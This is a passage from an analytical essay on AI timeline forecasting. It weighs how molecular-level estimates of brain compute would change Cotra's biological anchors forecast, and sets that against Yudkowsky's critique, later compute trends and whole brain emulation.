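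Both assumptions behind the figure of 10.8 come from Cotra's model, but they are not equally secure. The exponent is, if anything, too low, because Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model's training data should grow in direct proportion to its parameters. Direct proportion would make the rise 12 orders of magnitude.

The link between F and P is harder to defend in this case. The rate at which a given kinase adds phosphate depends on its structure, which is largely the same in cells with the same genome. A program could therefore do an enormous amount of computation for each cell's chemistry without learning separate rate constants for each cell. P would then stay near 3 × 10¹⁴, and the horizon anchors would rise by six orders of magnitude. They would rise by the full 10.8 orders only if the extra molecules also store separately learned information, as Gallistel's theory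 of memory might imply.

The following estimates convert these increases to years, assuming that the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that better algorithms halve the required training FLOP every 2.5 years. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042. Each extra order of magnitude in training FLOP delays the forecast by roughly two and a half years before that date and four years after it. The medium-horizon median becomes affordable in the mid-2040s with Cotra's value for the brain. Adding six orders of magnitude delays this to the late 2060s, and adding 10.8 instead delays it to the 2090s.

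Even those dates are too early, because they were calculated with no limit on how much algorithms can improve. The later date requires a billionfold improvement, whereas the limit for the lifetime anchor was a factor of 100. Without better algorithms, the largest training run anyone could afford in 2100 would be about 10³⁶ FLOP, and five of the six medians in the last column exceed that. The distributions are wide, so some chance of transformative AI this century would remain, but most of the forecast's probability would move past 2100.

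A forecaster who gives the high figure only a 10% chance, the most Carlsmith's estimate allows, would change their forecast much less. With everything else unchanged, Cotra's 78% would fall by at most about eight percentage points, and by less in practice because Cotra's distribution for brain compute was already broad.

Cotra suggested that the long-horizon estimate could be too small, possibly because "the human brain is much more powerful than we think". Cotra saw no strong reason to be confident of that, and gave about an 80% chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough.

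### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the whole method was unsound. The essay opens with an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that a brain and an artificial system may use resources in entirely different ways, so we can't infer what one needs from what the other consumes. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

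The objection applies to Thagard's estimate as much as to Carlsmith's. If we can't infer how much computation an artificial design needs from how much the brain uses, then learning that neurons do a million times more computation should not change anyone's forecast.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In particular, Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would arrive by the route in the model, which was to train one enormous network. That is a brute-force method, and someone may find a more efficient one first. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky therefore treated the result as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI is likely to take.

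This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it gives little support to arguments for late AI based on molecular estimates. Raising the limit on how late AI may arrive does not make it arrive later. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, the limit would be so far in the future that it would be nearly useless, and forecasters would have to rely on other evidence.

### How the forecast has changed

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. Cotra's main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that training with short horizons could work, and surprisingly fast progress. A new estimate of brain compute was not among them. In 2026, according to daily.dev, Cotra expected that by the end of the year AI agents would handle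 tasks that take a person 100 hours.

The largest error in the 2020 forecast was also unrelated to the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast's assumptions with later data. Cotra's model assumed that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year in the model's early period, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra had assumed. Cotra based that figure mainly on one study of image recognition and said it was the least researched part of the model.

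At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, an increase of 10.8 orders of magnitude would take between ten and eleven years. That rate may not last through so large an increase, but it makes the delay from a higher brain estimate far less certain than it appears from Cotra's trends.

Yudkowsky's record in the same review is mixed. The new paradigm he expected had not appeared, and the growth of computation had remained a useful guide to progress. His belief that AI would arrive well before the 2050s looked much better. Newer forecasts have largely stopped depending on estimates of brain compute. The AI Futures Project, for instance, estimates the effective compute required for an automated programmer by extrapolating from the length of the tasks that AI systems can already do, so a different estimate for the brain would not change its forecast.

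### What AI does with its compute in 2026

Current systems allow a more direct test. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-3's training in 2020 at about 10²³ FLOP and says the physical computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying the same growth rate to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's 2022 PaLM model gives 4 × 10²⁶. A fair guess for training a frontier model in 2026 is therefore 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

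Estimating the computation such a model uses once it is trained takes more guesswork. If the developer trained it on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it would have about 1.6 trillion parameters. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so at 100 tokens a second the model would use roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Long inputs raise this figure, and designs that use only some of their parameters for each token lower it. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure would still be within Carlsmith's synapse-level range.

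METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, that length had grown from seconds to nearly a full day by 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts lengths of years or even decades for software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

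If a machine does a job at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the job does not require 10²¹. Even 1,000 copies of an agent running at once would use only 3 × 10¹⁷. Adding the computation used in training does not close the gap either. By this estimate, a frontier training run uses about 300 times the lifetime total of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only about one three-thousandth of the total at 10²¹.

Comparisons with other animals make the high figure look even stranger. Cotra put a mouse's brain at about 10¹² FLOP/s, and in 2020 expected the best models to be somewhat more capable than bees and well short of mice. If proteins raise every brain's total a millionfold, the mouse figure becomes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, thousands of times what a frontier model uses to write software. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires the molecular total has to explain why so much computation gives a mouse so little intelligence, though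 the comparison is inexact because a mouse does many things that a language model cannot, such as control a body.

Brain compute covers every cognitive task a person can do, and AI does not yet match people at all of them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists running a business among the things AI still does badly. The remaining tasks may be the ones that need the computation molecules do inside cells, which would support the high estimate. But poor training data, slow feedback or weak long-term memory could also explain AI's failures, and fixing those problems would not require a million times more FLOP/s.

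Learning from little experience is a better candidate for an ability that depends on the extra computation. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equated with about 100 human lifetimes of reading. People learn to talk and reason from much less, conceivably because their brains do far more computation on each experience. The success of a model trained on vastly more data cannot rule this out, but it does show that data can substitute for whatever the brain is doing in a large and growing range of work. A forecast of AI's effects on the world depends mainly on whether data can substitute in this way.

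### Emulating a brain is a different goal

This evidence from AI bears on how little computation a task needs, not on how brains do the task, and brains may use more than the minimum. For example, a program can time a blink with a counter, but the ferret's Purkinje cell may still store the interval in its chemistry.

The distinction matters most for whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a particular brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Cotra treated emulation as a separate technology that a transformative model might help develop. Unlike a language model, an emulation has to reproduce a particular person's memories, habits and moods, including changes that unfold over days. If it is also supposed to respond correctly to a drug that blocks a kinase, it needs some representation of what that kinase does.

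Counts of molecules are therefore more relevant to emulation than to AI, though they don't determine how much compute emulation needs. The cell-output argument applies here too. If a few variables per synapse predict everything a cell will later send to its neighbors, the emulator can leave out the rest. OpenWorm's experience with 302 neurons suggests that finding those variables may be harder than getting enough compute.
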